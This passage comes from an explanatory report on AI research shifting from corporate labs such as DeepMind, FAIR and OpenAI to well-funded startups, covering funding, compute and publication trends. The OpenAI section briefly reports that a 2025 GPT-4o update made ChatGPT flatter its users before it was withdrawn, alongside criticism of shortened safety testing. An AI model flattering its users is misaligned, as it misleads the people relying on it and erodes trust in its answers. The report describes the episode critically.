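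On August 5, 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu took over with the title of senior vice president and now oversees Gemini's development, the unit's frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and its tools for developers. Dean left after 27 years to start a company with three other well-known Google researchers, and Alphabet became one of its founding investors. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

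In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis explain why Hassabis stepped down as CEO of Google DeepMind. Pichai wrote that the company had to speed up its AI work and also help shape the future of AGI and science, and that the new roles would let it do both. He said that he and Hassabis had been discussing such a role for a long time. Hassabis wrote that he thought AGI was close and wanted to be free of daily management to think about the larger questions. Neither memo mentions that Gemini 3.5 Pro, the next flagship model, was months behind its June target, or that Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, had gone to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes the change in the context of the delay and departures.

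Several people saw the appointment as a victory for products. A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that leaders of Google Cloud, the company's main source of AI revenue, had cheered the appointment and that Kavukcuoglu was likely to steer Gemini more toward products. Some DeepMind employees told Axios that the unit was losing influence because it was now led by a senior vice president instead of a chief executive. Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, wrote that Google needed to catch up in coding while Hassabis cared more about other directions in fundamental research, such as world models, which learn to predict how an environment will behave.

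Others thought that little had changed. Peers argued in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu had already been running DeepMind day to day. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, likewise said that Kavukcuoglu had led the research for quite some time and that the announcement only made this official. Zhao Ying translated his comment in *Research Veterans Depart*, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn's summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

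Earlier changes at Google support Peers and Mallaby on the timing. Google told staff in 2023 that the merged unit's research would feed Google's products, and by mid-2025 it had put the same executive in charge of both. If DeepMind gave up some of its independence for the sake of products, it did so mostly between 2023 and mid-2025. Kavukcuoglu's background is in research rather than product management. He started DeepMind's deep learning team, and Pichai credits him with work on DQN, the program that learned to play Atari games.

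The change may matter more for the research that Hassabis used to protect. Some people who had worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and three said he had made winning a Nobel Prize one of DeepMind's business objectives. He shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. His allies inside Google denied that he neglected the business. If he did put science first, long-term research at DeepMind has lost its most powerful defender. Hassabis can still advise as chief scientist, but Kavukcuoglu will make the daily decisions about people and chips. An Alphabet spokesperson said Hassabis will have few direct reports.

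A lot of science other than LLM work continues at Alphabet. Hassabis still runs Isomorphic Labs, which grew out of DeepMind and uses AI to look for new drugs, and he says he will spend more time there. Google Research still has the subjects it kept in 2023, and Pichai's memo mentions recent advances in robotics, although the robotics models also carry the Gemini name. Isomorphic is a counterexample to the claim that everything has turned into LLM work. It is weaker evidence against the claim that everything has turned into product work, because it is a commercial company with large drug makers as partners. Dean's explanation for leaving is also relevant to the claim about product work. He told the New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

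### Meta

FAIR was the company laboratory most like a university. Yann LeCun had begun his career at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and former employees told CNBC in May 2025 that he brought its methods to FAIR. Small teams could pursue very uncertain projects, and nobody expected every project to work.

Former employees date FAIR's shift toward product work to Meta's layoffs. Starting in late 2022, Meta cut 21,000 jobs, nearly a quarter of its staff, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called 2023 the "year of efficiency." Several of the former employees said managers told FAIR's researchers to work more closely with product teams. ChatGPT surprised Meta in the same months, and Zuckerberg and other executives became convinced that LLMs would change the industry. After that, managers had less reason to support projects far from the core business. Research on using AI to improve drug treatments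 was one of the projects that lost support. Alphabet kept its drug research going in a separate company with its own partners, while FAIR's had to compete for support inside a company that earns its money from advertising.

A separate group, GenAI, was responsible for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, and the company's chatbot. From 2024 Chris Cox, the chief product officer, oversaw both FAIR and GenAI, which people familiar with the matter described as a way to bridge the gap between them. They also said that GenAI had higher standing in the company and took more and more computing power and staff from FAIR. Many researchers moved to GenAI or left Meta. Kim Hazelwood, a director who helped oversee the unit that manages computing for FAIR's researchers, lost her job in early 2025, when Meta cut 5 percent of its workforce.

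In April 2025 Joelle Pineau, who had led Meta's FAIR laboratory since 2023, announced that she was leaving. Former employees told CNBC that they were not surprised and saw her departure as confirming Meta's move away from research. Pineau disagreed, saying that exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organisation still had strong support and that the timing was personal. A spokesperson said that Meta's commitment to FAIR remained strong. To replace Pineau, Meta hired back Rob Fergus, one of FAIR's founders, from Google DeepMind. He called Meta's commitment to long-term research "unwavering."

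The layoffs and leadership changes are on record. The transfer of compute and staff would be the most direct evidence that product work displaced research, but it is reported mostly by people CNBC does not name. CNBC interviewed more than a dozen AI professionals across Silicon Valley, including some former employees with direct knowledge, and the accounts from Meta are consistent with one another. Nobody gave a figure for FAIR's share of Meta's chips before or after 2023. Meta's replies don't contradict the accounts in any detail, since a company can be committed to a laboratory and still shrink it.

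Later events fit the former employees' account better than the company's. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI organisation, including some at FAIR. The next month LeCun, who had long argued that LLMs would not lead to human-level intelligence, announced that he was leaving to start a company.

Former employees told CNBC that some staff worried Meta had become less able to produce its own breakthroughs. CNBC gives R1 as an example of Meta having to chase its rivals. The Chinese company DeepSeek released this reasoning model in January 2025, reportedly after training it for a fraction of the usual cost, and took Meta by surprise. Meta quickly built some of DeepSeek's techniques into Llama 4, which it released in April to a mixed reception. Meta was behind on this important development, but so were other firms, and FAIR might have missed it even with more chips. Meta could copy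 the techniques within about three months because DeepSeek had published them, and companies have long let others pay for research for this reason.

### OpenAI

OpenAI was itself a laboratory, so it did not have to attach one to its products. By 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to turn it from a non-profit into a for-profit company. In May of that year, after pressure from civic leaders and former employees, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control while the business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Discovery Loop, which Dean and his colleagues started, has the same legal form. This form lets managers pursue a long-term goal but does not oblige them to fund any particular research.

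One can test whether Google or Meta shifted from research to products by checking whether people moved from a research group to a product group. OpenAI's structure makes this test hard to apply, because a new training method there is research and, once it works, becomes the next product. For example, the reasoning model o1 came from work on a new way of using LLMs, and OpenAI immediately sold access to it.

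Pressure to release models is easier to document, though the public evidence concerns safety testing more than open-ended research. OpenAI runs preparedness evaluations to check whether a model could help someone do serious harm. According to CNBC, the results OpenAI published for o1 came from earlier versions of the model. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the tests had used near-final versions and that the later changes were too small to matter, but he agreed that the company should have explained this better. Critics also objected to reports that OpenAI had cut its testing time from months to days. Heidecke said testing had become more efficient, and a spokesperson said the company had given it more computing power and staff.

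METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, had less time with o3 and o4-mini than with earlier models, and wrote that it could not robustly assess what they could do. In the same month, April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the change within days because the chatbot had begun to flatter its users. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call."

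At least in that instance, OpenAI put how much users liked a product ahead of its own specialists' judgement. Researchers who propose work without an obvious benefit to users might be treated similarly, but this is an inference from one decision about a chatbot's behaviour. The decision doesn't show how OpenAI divides its chips between the next release and longer-term work. That figure would settle the question for OpenAI, as it would for Meta.

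## New companies founded to do long-term AI research

Some researchers who left these laboratories have raised large sums to do long-term research in their own companies. Investors call these companies neolabs. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* uses the word for a start-up that concentrates on long-term technical breakthroughs, and traces the first ones to teams from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and universities. In *The Rise of NeoLabs*, Kotite and Rosenberg estimate that researcher-led laboratories have raised more than $40 billion since 2024. Kotite and Rosenberg are partners at Radical, a venture capital firm that has invested in one of the companies described below, so they have a financial interest in the trend.

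If the new companies do the work that Google, Meta and Microsoft have dropped, that research has moved rather than shrunk. But a start-up can continue its research only while it has money, and if it doesn't publish the results, its work replaces only part of what an open laboratory like FAIR provided.

### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company's one declared goal is to build a safe AI system far more capable than people. According to Fortune (2024), the founders promised "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles."

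SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and $2 billion more in April 2025 at $32 billion. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested in SSI, and that its next generation of chips, Vera Rubin, would increase SSI's compute about tenfold. It did not disclose the amount, which press reports put at $5 billion. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) puts the total for the three rounds at about $8 billion. However, ifeng's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites the data company PitchBook as saying SSI had raised $7 billion before NVIDIA's investment, which would make the total about $12 billion.

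With that money SSI employs roughly 50 people, and by late November 2026 it had released no model, product or paper. Gavin Baker, one of its investors, had said that a model would come out in August. In the days before the expected launch, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported a guess among AI experts that SSI had built a model that updates its weights as it reads. An ordinary LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so it doesn't retain what it reads in a conversation once the conversation ends. No model appeared in August, or after more rumours in October.

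Outsiders can't tell whether SSI's research is exploratory, though Sutskever's view that the field needs new ideas more than larger models suggests that it is. The work also doesn't fit neatly under fundamental research, since the company intends to make a product. But that product is so distant that it probably does little to constrain this year's research. In that respect the work resembles the "oriented basic research" of the OECD manual.

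### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean left Google in August 2026 to start Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. On December 2, Dean announced that it had raised $1.2 billion (Dean, 2026, *Our Seed Round*). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round. Alphabet and more than 200 individuals, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, also invested.

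Discovery Loop has 43 staff. In the company's first days, they built their own systems for storing files, tracking changes to code and scheduling work on the chips, so that AI agents could run experiments with little help. An agent changes some code or a training method and runs a test, and the system uses the result to decide what to improve next. Dean reports more than 5,000 of these automated loops so far, and says that productivity per person is at least ten times what the team has seen elsewhere, by various metrics he doesn't name.

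This kind of research needs a result that a computer can score. An agent is well suited to testing whether a change makes training faster, because the answer is a number that arrives in hours or days. It is less suited to working out why a model generalises. Unless the company finds a way around this, its loops will favour quick, measurable improvements, much as release deadlines do at a large firm. However, a system that ran enough small experiments could also test strange ideas that a manager would refuse.

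Discovery Loop's aim of automating research and development isn't unusual either. FutureSearch notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both openly trying to do the same, and finds it hard to see what sets Discovery Loop apart. Agents that write code run on LLMs, so the company is using the dominant approach rather than looking for a replacement. It may still produce fundamental results, especially in the sciences, but it is weak evidence that exploratory research has moved to new companies.

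### Companies that look beyond LLMs

LeCun's own company, AMI, is a better example. FutureSearch sums up its strategy as "betting against LLMs." LeCun wants machines that learn how the physical world behaves, which he thinks text alone cannot teach. AMI comes closest to directly replacing part of FAIR, because LeCun is continuing a programme he pursued at Meta. But FAIR also employed many researchers who did not share his views, and it supported projects far from his own, such as the drug research that Meta stopped backing. AMI is unlikely to reproduce that range because it is built around one person's conviction.

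David Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a British company that began in 2026. NeuronFeed's directory *All AI startups* lists a $1.1 billion seed round and describes the company's goal as a "superlearner" that reaches superintelligence through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Every leading company now applies reinforcement learning to LLMs, so Silver's work is more exploratory if his systems learn mostly from their own experience than if they start from a trained LLM. FutureSearch counts Ineffable and SSI among the more mysterious laboratories.

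Flapping Airplanes is much smaller and has less famous founders. Ben Spector, a Stanford PhD student, started it to try training methods inspired by biology. Low (2026) reports that in January 2026 it raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation from investors including GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm. A university grant for the same idea might have paid for a few students and a few dozen chips.

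Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving her job as OpenAI's technology chief, has taken a more commercial route. It launched in February 2025 and raised $2 billion that July at a valuation of $12 billion. The AI Track's *Mira Murati’s Thinking Machines Lab Signs Nvidia Deal* dates its first product, Tinker, to October 2025. Tinker lets customers adapt existing open-weight models to their own purposes. The company later released its own model, Inkling. FutureSearch reports that Inkling scored roughly 20 points below the leading models on an index where the top five scored in the mid-to-high 50s.

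Investors have put perhaps four times as much money into SSI, which has released no products, as into Thinking Machines, which released products quickly. So founders can raise money in this market without a product, at least if they are as well known as Sutskever.

### What investors are buying

Investors in these companies expect a small chance of an enormous return. Suppose a fund buys into a company valued at $32 billion and thinks it has a 5 percent chance of success and will otherwise be worth nothing. To break even on average, the fund needs success to make the company worth $640 billion, or more once later share issues dilute its stake. A company valued at $1.5 billion with the same odds would need to reach only $30 billion. A laboratory with a high valuation therefore has to aim for something on the scale of OpenAI or Anthropic, and a useful but modest discovery would count as a failure.

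Revenue forecasts have little to do with why investors fund these companies. When Thinking Machines launched, The Information remarked that investors must be weighing something other than sales, since the company had none. Radical Ventures writes that SSI's team and goals mattered more than anything it had demonstrated. The firm also describes leading AI researchers as an "asset class." Researchers can resign, but the description makes some financial sense because a large company may buy a failed lab for its staff. Meta reportedly tried to buy SSI in June 2025. SSI refused, and its co-founder Gross soon left for Meta.

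The investment firm Radical Ventures argues that large technology firms have little incentive to abandon the Transformer after spending billions on it, while a new laboratory has nothing to protect. This is plausible, and John Langford's experience at Microsoft fits it. But a large firm can also afford a dozen side projects, and it can buy or copy a rival design once someone else has shown that it works. A start-up might therefore find a successor to the Transformer first but still struggle to keep the profits.

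S&P Global (2026) revisited the generative AI companies that were best funded at the start of 2024 and found that, two years later, three of the top ten were bankrupt, hollowed out or "acqui-hired" (a larger company had hired their staff without necessarily buying the firm). Most companies on the wider list built models for sale, so their record is not a fair forecast for laboratories with more patient backers. It does suggest that capital can disappear well within the ten years that a long research programme may need.

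How long a company's funding lasts depends mostly on how much compute it uses. Suppose a company has $1.2 billion and rents chips at a hypothetical $2 per chip per hour. Running 20,000 chips all year would cost $350 million, so the money would last about three years after accounting for salaries. With 100,000 chips, it would run out in eight months. Dean writes that Discovery Loop already runs experiments at a scale comparable to much larger organisations, so it may need to raise money again fairly soon, though a discount from Alphabet would make its funding last longer.

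### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Alphabet has invested in Discovery Loop and supplies its cloud computing, Nolan reported when the company launched. It also holds shares in SSI and, through GV, in Flapping Airplanes. Alphabet has tied its own laboratory to Gemini, but it owns part of several laboratories that Google does not manage. If one of them finds something important, Alphabet profits from its shares and perhaps as an early customer.

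Nvidia's position is similar. Globes expects SSI to spend much of Nvidia's money on Nvidia's chips. If it does, Nvidia will in effect have paid for its SSI shares with chips that cost much less to make than to buy. At $22,000 a chip, the price Harvard is considering, $5 billion would buy about 230,000 GPUs, more than xAI had in 2025. Vera Rubin systems are newer and surely more expensive, so SSI will get fewer.

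Thinking Machines has a comparable deal. NVIDIA invested in it and agreed to supply at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, which is as much electrical power as a very large data centre uses. According to the announcement, the systems will train the laboratory's models and run platforms that let customers adapt AI to their needs, and the two companies will design training and serving systems for NVIDIA's chips. Supplying this much computing would make little sense unless the companies expected Thinking Machines to have customers.

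Hardware can also influence research unintentionally. SSI used Google's cloud as its main supplier from April 2025 and relied on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Moving to Nvidia's chips means rewriting and retuning code. More important, both kinds of chip work best on the large matrix multiplications that Transformers consist of. Noam Shazeer has described the Transformer as a design that suited the chips of its day, which implies that a rival design may look slow only because nobody has built a chip for it. This problem is more likely to affect a method inspired by biology, like the one at Flapping Airplanes, than a better way of training LLMs.

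SSI may be able to influence Nvidia's hardware, because their agreement includes work on Nvidia's current and future computing platforms. Sutskever's researchers could ask for features that their methods need. No public announcement shows a supplier choosing a start-up's research questions, and any effect of the chips on research is inferred from how the chips work.

### How product pressure returns

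In a start-up, pressure on researchers comes from the next funding round, rather than from a manager as it can in a large firm. FutureSearch (2026) argues that SSI's $8 billion protects it from this pressure for a long time. However, Globes reported in August that some of SSI's investors were believed to be pressing Sutskever to show progress toward a launch. Both could be right, because a company with plenty of cash can ignore pressure from shareholders until it wants something from them.

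Secrecy makes the problem worse, because publishing is one way for a company to show investors that its scientists are good, and SSI has given that up. It can still show its work privately to one backer at a time, and Nvidia got what it called "rare access" to the research before investing. But most funds, unlike Nvidia, cannot judge that kind of work. The most convincing evidence for them would be a model that people can try, which is a product or close to one.

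Sutskever has softened his position slightly. In November 2025, according to FutureSearch, he acknowledged that even a company heading straight for superintelligence would probably release its AI gradually. FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, gives a 40 percent chance that SSI will show nothing to the public before the end of 2028. It gives a 30 percent chance that SSI will first show a paper or demonstration, and a 24 percent chance that it will first release a model for outside developers.

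Discovery Loop had its first contact with customers within four months. Dean writes that it has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. These may be research partners, and even a very open laboratory needs to know whether its methods work on real problems. Still, the first outsiders to see the results are businesses, not the wider research community. Its status as a public benefit corporation does not oblige it to publish.

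### The money compared with one large company's

Google plans to spend $205 billion in 2026, or about $560 million a day, according to CNBC's Arjun Kharpal, quoted in The Week's *Google* (2026). The table shows how many days Google would take to spend the start-ups' funding at that rate.

| Company | Stated aim | Reported money raised | Equivalent in Google's 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence | $8 billion | 14 days |
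| Thinking Machines Lab | Customisable AI | $2 billion | 4 days |
| Discovery Loop | Automated research | $1.2 billion | 2 days |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Superintelligence through reinforcement learning | $1.1 billion | 2 days |
| Flapping Airplanes | New ways of training, inspired by biology | $180 million | 8 hours |
| All researcher-led laboratories since 2024 | Various | More than $40 billion | At least 71 days |

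The comparison makes the start-ups look smaller than they are. Google's figure is capital expenditure, which covers data centres and chips for search, YouTube and cloud customers as well as for AI research. Nobody outside Google knows how much of it supports long-term work. The figure also excludes researchers' salaries, which the start-ups must pay from the money they raised. The start-ups' totals cover several years of spending rather than one, and the figure for Thinking Machines omits Nvidia's later investment.

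DeepMind's costs in 2019 are a fairer comparison. Its accounts for that year show administrative expenses of about £717 million (roughly $0.9 billion). The $1.5 billion that Brookings gives for 2019 matches the £1.1 billion of accumulated debt that Alphabet waived for DeepMind that year, not a year's spending. SSI, Discovery Loop, Ineffable and Flapping Airplanes have together raised about $10.5 billion, enough to run DeepMind at its 2019 costs for about eleven years. Chips and researchers cost far more now, so the money would not last that long, but it is enough for a lot of research. A laboratory of 50 people with $8 billion has more money per scientist than FAIR or DeepMind could offer in their open years.

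The money is also concentrated in a few companies. NEA, another venture capital firm, estimates that private AI laboratories are together worth about $1.68 trillion, with 93.6 percent of that in companies building general-purpose models at the frontier, almost entirely OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and SSI. All other laboratories, including those for biotechnology, robotics and scientific discovery, account for the remaining $108 billion or so. These valuations reflect investors' expectations more than research budgets. Even so, an investor looking for the next OpenAI has little reason to back a small group studying a narrow scientific question, which is a large part of what the company laboratories used to support.

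### Who joins and who does not

In June 2026, two of Google's best-known researchers resigned in the same week to join existing AI companies rather than new research companies. Southern (2026), in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*, reported that Shazeer was going to OpenAI and that John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, was going to Anthropic. Both men could surely have raised a large seed round. Jumper's choice is more surprising because his reputation rests on a scientific problem rather than chatbots, and Anthropic's main business is selling LLMs.

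Frontier companies likely attract researchers partly because they already have compute, which a new company has to raise money for. They probably also attract researchers who believe LLMs will do much of the science themselves and want to work where the best ones are. Two people are too few to show a trend, though, and six weeks later Dean and his three co-founders moved in the opposite direction. People have also left the start-ups, including Gross from SSI and co-founders and senior staff from Thinking Machines.

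SSI and Discovery Loop together employ fewer than 100 people, and Microsoft moved about half that many out of its research laboratory in one transfer. Some recruits to the new companies never worked at a large firm. Low reports that the dozens of new laboratories have set off a recruiting frenzy among academics, drawing promising students out of universities. A student who leaves a PhD for one of them may get far more compute and more freedom to choose problems, but research the student would have published at the university may stay inside the company.

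## What company laboratories publish and what they withhold

Companies contributed to a growing share of published AI research for about two decades. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found that the share of papers at leading conferences with company co-authors rose from 22 to 38 percent by 2020. Researchers who tracked conference papers beyond 2020 found that the companies' share then fell. The share has changed much less among preprints, which are posted online before or instead of formal review.

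### The fall at conferences

*The embrace of open science* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examines how well AI papers document their experiments. The researchers collected 56,800 papers from the main programmes of five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024 and used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer the same questions about each one, including whether any author worked for a company. The model answered that question correctly for about 96 percent of the 160 papers that the researchers also labelled by hand. Among the 52,328 papers that report experiments, the share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell.

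The researchers suggest that companies may have grown reluctant to publish the work closest to their products as AI research became more profitable. What companies still submit may be "essentially academic research" by people with academic habits, and they can release the code and data because these no longer give them an edge. Some of the study's other results fit this explanation. University papers documented their experiments more fully than papers with company authors until 2017, but company papers did better from 2018. The explanation is still a conjecture, since the researchers had no data on what companies held back.

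Coakley and colleagues also write that the number of company papers has declined, but their chart shows companies' share of papers. The five conferences published 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of company papers would have fallen only if the share had dropped by more than about 45 percent, for example from 40 percent to below 22. If the share had dropped from 40 to 30 percent, the number would have risen from about 2,650 to 3,600. They plot the yearly shares without printing the values, so readers cannot tell exactly how many papers companies contributed.

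Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) found a similar peak with a different method in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*. The usual databases miss many conference papers, so they extracted authors' employers directly from the files of 20,549 papers at two conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. They counted 1,919 papers with both university and company authors. The share of such papers was flat from 2010 to 2017, rose until 2020 or 2021 and then fell. Eight of the ten most frequent university partners were Chinese. Microsoft Research Asia contributed to 612 of the joint papers and the Chinese company Alibaba to 544, compared with 57 for Google, so a change of policy at Microsoft and Alibaba could change the overall trend.

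Companies pulled back from some areas of AI research more than others. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared five subfields in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, using 106,622 conference papers from 2000 to 2024. Collaboration with industry shrank in machine learning, while research on web search stayed strongly industry-driven. In language processing, the subfield closest to LLMs, they describe a shift toward large collaborations led by firms.

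### Funding and preprints

Funding acknowledgements are another measure of companies' involvement. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two co-authors, 2025) examined them in 49,811 papers at ten conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 0.6 percent in 1998 to 4 percent in 2016 and 11 percent in 2020, then slipped to 9 percent in 2022. These figures are much lower than the co-authorship figures because company employees seldom acknowledge their own employer as a funder, so the measure probably captures mainly money that companies give to others. The ten conferences do not include NeurIPS, which the database did not cover.

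Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies were moving to cheaper and faster ways to publish. Their examples are the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4, which the companies released without submitting them to a conference. Both reports came out in 2023, so they cannot explain a decline between 2020 and 2022. Gnewuch and Ruas also mention the pandemic, which made preprints more popular, and cost-cutting at the companies.

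Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort authors' employers in the AI category of arXiv, the main preprint server in computer science. The yearly number of papers with at least one company author tripled, from 3,257 in 2021 to 10,035 in 2025, while the category's total grew from about 12,500 to 44,800. As a share of the papers that the model could classify, company papers slipped from 38 to 35 percent. If companies had simply moved from conferences to preprints, their share should have held up or risen.

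The model could not classify about a third of the papers, so Maganur and Kejriwal inspected 50 of these by hand for each year and assigned the rest in the same proportions. This puts the company share at 36 percent in both 2021 and 2025. Because the samples are small, the overall share for 2025 has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points, and the estimates could easily miss a modest rise or fall.

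| Study | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | Papers with a company author, ten conferences | 2000–2020 | Rise from 22 to 38 percent |
| Coakley and colleagues | Experimental papers with a company author, five conferences | 2014–2024 | Peak in 2018–2021, then a fall |
| Yamauchi and Katsurai | Papers with both university and company authors, two conferences | 2010–2023 | Peak in 2020–2021, then a fall |
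| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers that acknowledge company funding, ten conferences | 1998–2022 | Peak of 11 percent in 2020, 9 percent in 2022 |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints with a company author | 2021–2025 | 36 percent in both 2021 and 2025, after adjustment |

Most of these studies count a paper as a company paper if even one author has a company address. One of the papers that Coakley and colleagues labelled by hand, on learning in neural circuits, had authors from the University of Washington, McGill, the University of Montreal and two research institutes. It counts as industry-affiliated because it also lists a Samsung laboratory in Montreal. The rule measures how often companies take part in research, but it gives little information about who chose the question or paid for most of the work.

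The choice of papers to count matters just as much. Poleg's online chart *Share of AI Papers with Corporate Authors*, which covers AI articles of every kind to 2025, shows companies on only a small minority of them. Companies concentrate at leading conferences, so their share there could fall while their share of the whole field stays small and steady. Poleg also warns that missing or revised employer records can change the historical shares, so part of any trend may come from the database.

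### How much attention company-funded papers get

Company papers may have more influence even if there are fewer of them. Gnewuch and Ruas report that the median paper with company funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or charitable funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. They also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4 percent and 2 percent of the other two groups.

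Those percentages are not directly comparable. They match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, so the threshold for a highly cited paper differs between groups. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations, a publicly funded one 893 and an unfunded one 380. The publicly funded group had five times as many papers, which raised its threshold. The medians are a safer comparison, and they still favour company funding by about two to one. Companies may also be good at picking researchers whose work would have drawn attention anyway.

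Company-funded research was less insular, meaning less inclined to cite work of its own kind, than publicly funded or unfunded research, although the paper's title also claims "greater insularity" for it. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but the other two groups favored their own kind even more strongly.

The third finding is that company-funded papers cite slightly more recent work. The cited works were on average 4.79 years old, against 4.92 years for publicly funded papers and 5.03 for unfunded ones. This gap of at most about three months could be entirely due to subject matter, since more of the company money went to fast-moving areas such as language processing. The average age of works cited by company-funded papers also fell steadily between 2018 and 2022, as expected when a field grows quickly and most of its papers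 are new.

### Joint papers with universities

Companies can also share research by writing papers with academics. About a fifth of the AI preprints in Maganur and Kejriwal's data have authors from both groups, and the number of such papers tripled between 2021 and 2025. They asked whether these papers are more or less common than expected by chance, since larger teams are more likely to include both kinds of author.

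Their benchmark imagines that each author on a paper comes at random from the whole field. Let a be the proportion of academics among authors and c the proportion of company researchers, with everybody in one group or the other. A paper with k authors then has both kinds with probability

P = 1 − aᵏ − cᵏ

If three-quarters of authors are academics, a team of five chosen at random has a 24 percent chance of being entirely academic and a 0.1 percent chance of being entirely from companies, so 76 percent of five-author papers should be joint. If the real figure is 20 percent, the collaboration index is 20 divided by 76, or about 0.26. The actual index was mostly between 0.23 and 0.37 from 2021 to 2025, and between 0.33 and 0.47 after adjusting for unclassified papers.

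Maganur and Kejriwal conclude that the LLM boom may be reinforcing the separation between universities and companies, and that the cost of computing is a likely cause. The collaboration index doesn't fully support this. People mostly write papers with their supervisors, students and close colleagues, so almost any two groups of institutions would score well below 1. The trend is more informative than the level, and the index was about the same in 2025 as in 2021, before ChatGPT. Of the subfields they examined, only human-computer interaction showed a significant rise in collaboration.

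Joint papers seem to resemble company research more than university research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) compared about 9,000 AI papers with the software their authors released. Purely academic work still made up most of the literature. Mixed teams chose questions and working practices closer to those of companies, and did better with both their papers and their code. Yue's comparison of people with two jobs found a similar pattern in topics. Yamauchi and Katsurai, however, found little difference in content between joint papers and others, and academics led most of the joint papers in their sample.

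### How secrecy came in

As late as 2019, it was reasonable to think that company research would stay open. In *Standing on the Feet of Giants*, an article on reproducibility, Gundersen argued that the field's move toward industry had not, in practice, brought more secrecy. He pointed out that Google, Facebook and Microsoft provided the software most AI researchers used, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, for free.

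OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 in March 2023 than it had about GPT-3 three years earlier. The GPT-3 report included enough detail for outsiders to calculate the training compute. The GPT-4 report was about 100 pages long and covered test scores and safety work at length, but it omitted the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the compute, the construction of the dataset and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

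Safety or competition alone would have been enough reason to withhold some of these details, but the remedies differ. If the concern is safety, a company could share the information confidentially with regulators or trusted academics. If it is competition, the company has a reason to keep the information from the experts who could use it best. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at the time and that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. He founded another company the following year, which has published nothing.

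In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the laboratory was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made Gemini look bad compared with its rivals. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company publishing the Transformer paper today.

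A person close to DeepMind defended the changes, telling the newspaper that they saved researchers from spending time on papers that would be rejected for strategic or competitive reasons, and that the laboratory still published hundreds of papers a year. In doing so, this person conceded the main point, that DeepMind turns down some papers because of their commercial value. The details rest on anonymous accounts, as with FAIR's lost computing power at Meta, but the two sides largely agree that the policy exists and disagree mainly about whether it is reasonable.

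The policy's six-month delay would lower the publication count only in the year it begins, because it moves papers from one year to the next, while the stricter standard for approval would lower the count every year. The delay may still matter a great deal to outsiders, because companies now release new models every few months and may have replaced a method by the time it appears in print.

### What companies still release

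Some of the most detailed descriptions of large models now come from Chinese companies. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that its model V3 has 671 billion weights, uses about 37 billion of them for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, the training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3's. Outsiders cannot make this estimate for GPT-4 because OpenAI did not disclose how many weights the model has or how many tokens it was trained on.

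DeepSeek also reported the type of chip it used and about 2.8 million chip-hours, which it priced at $5.6 million. It stated that the figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, though many news reports treated it as the cost of the whole project. The excluded part is the exploratory work, so the figure does not show how many other approaches the company tried.

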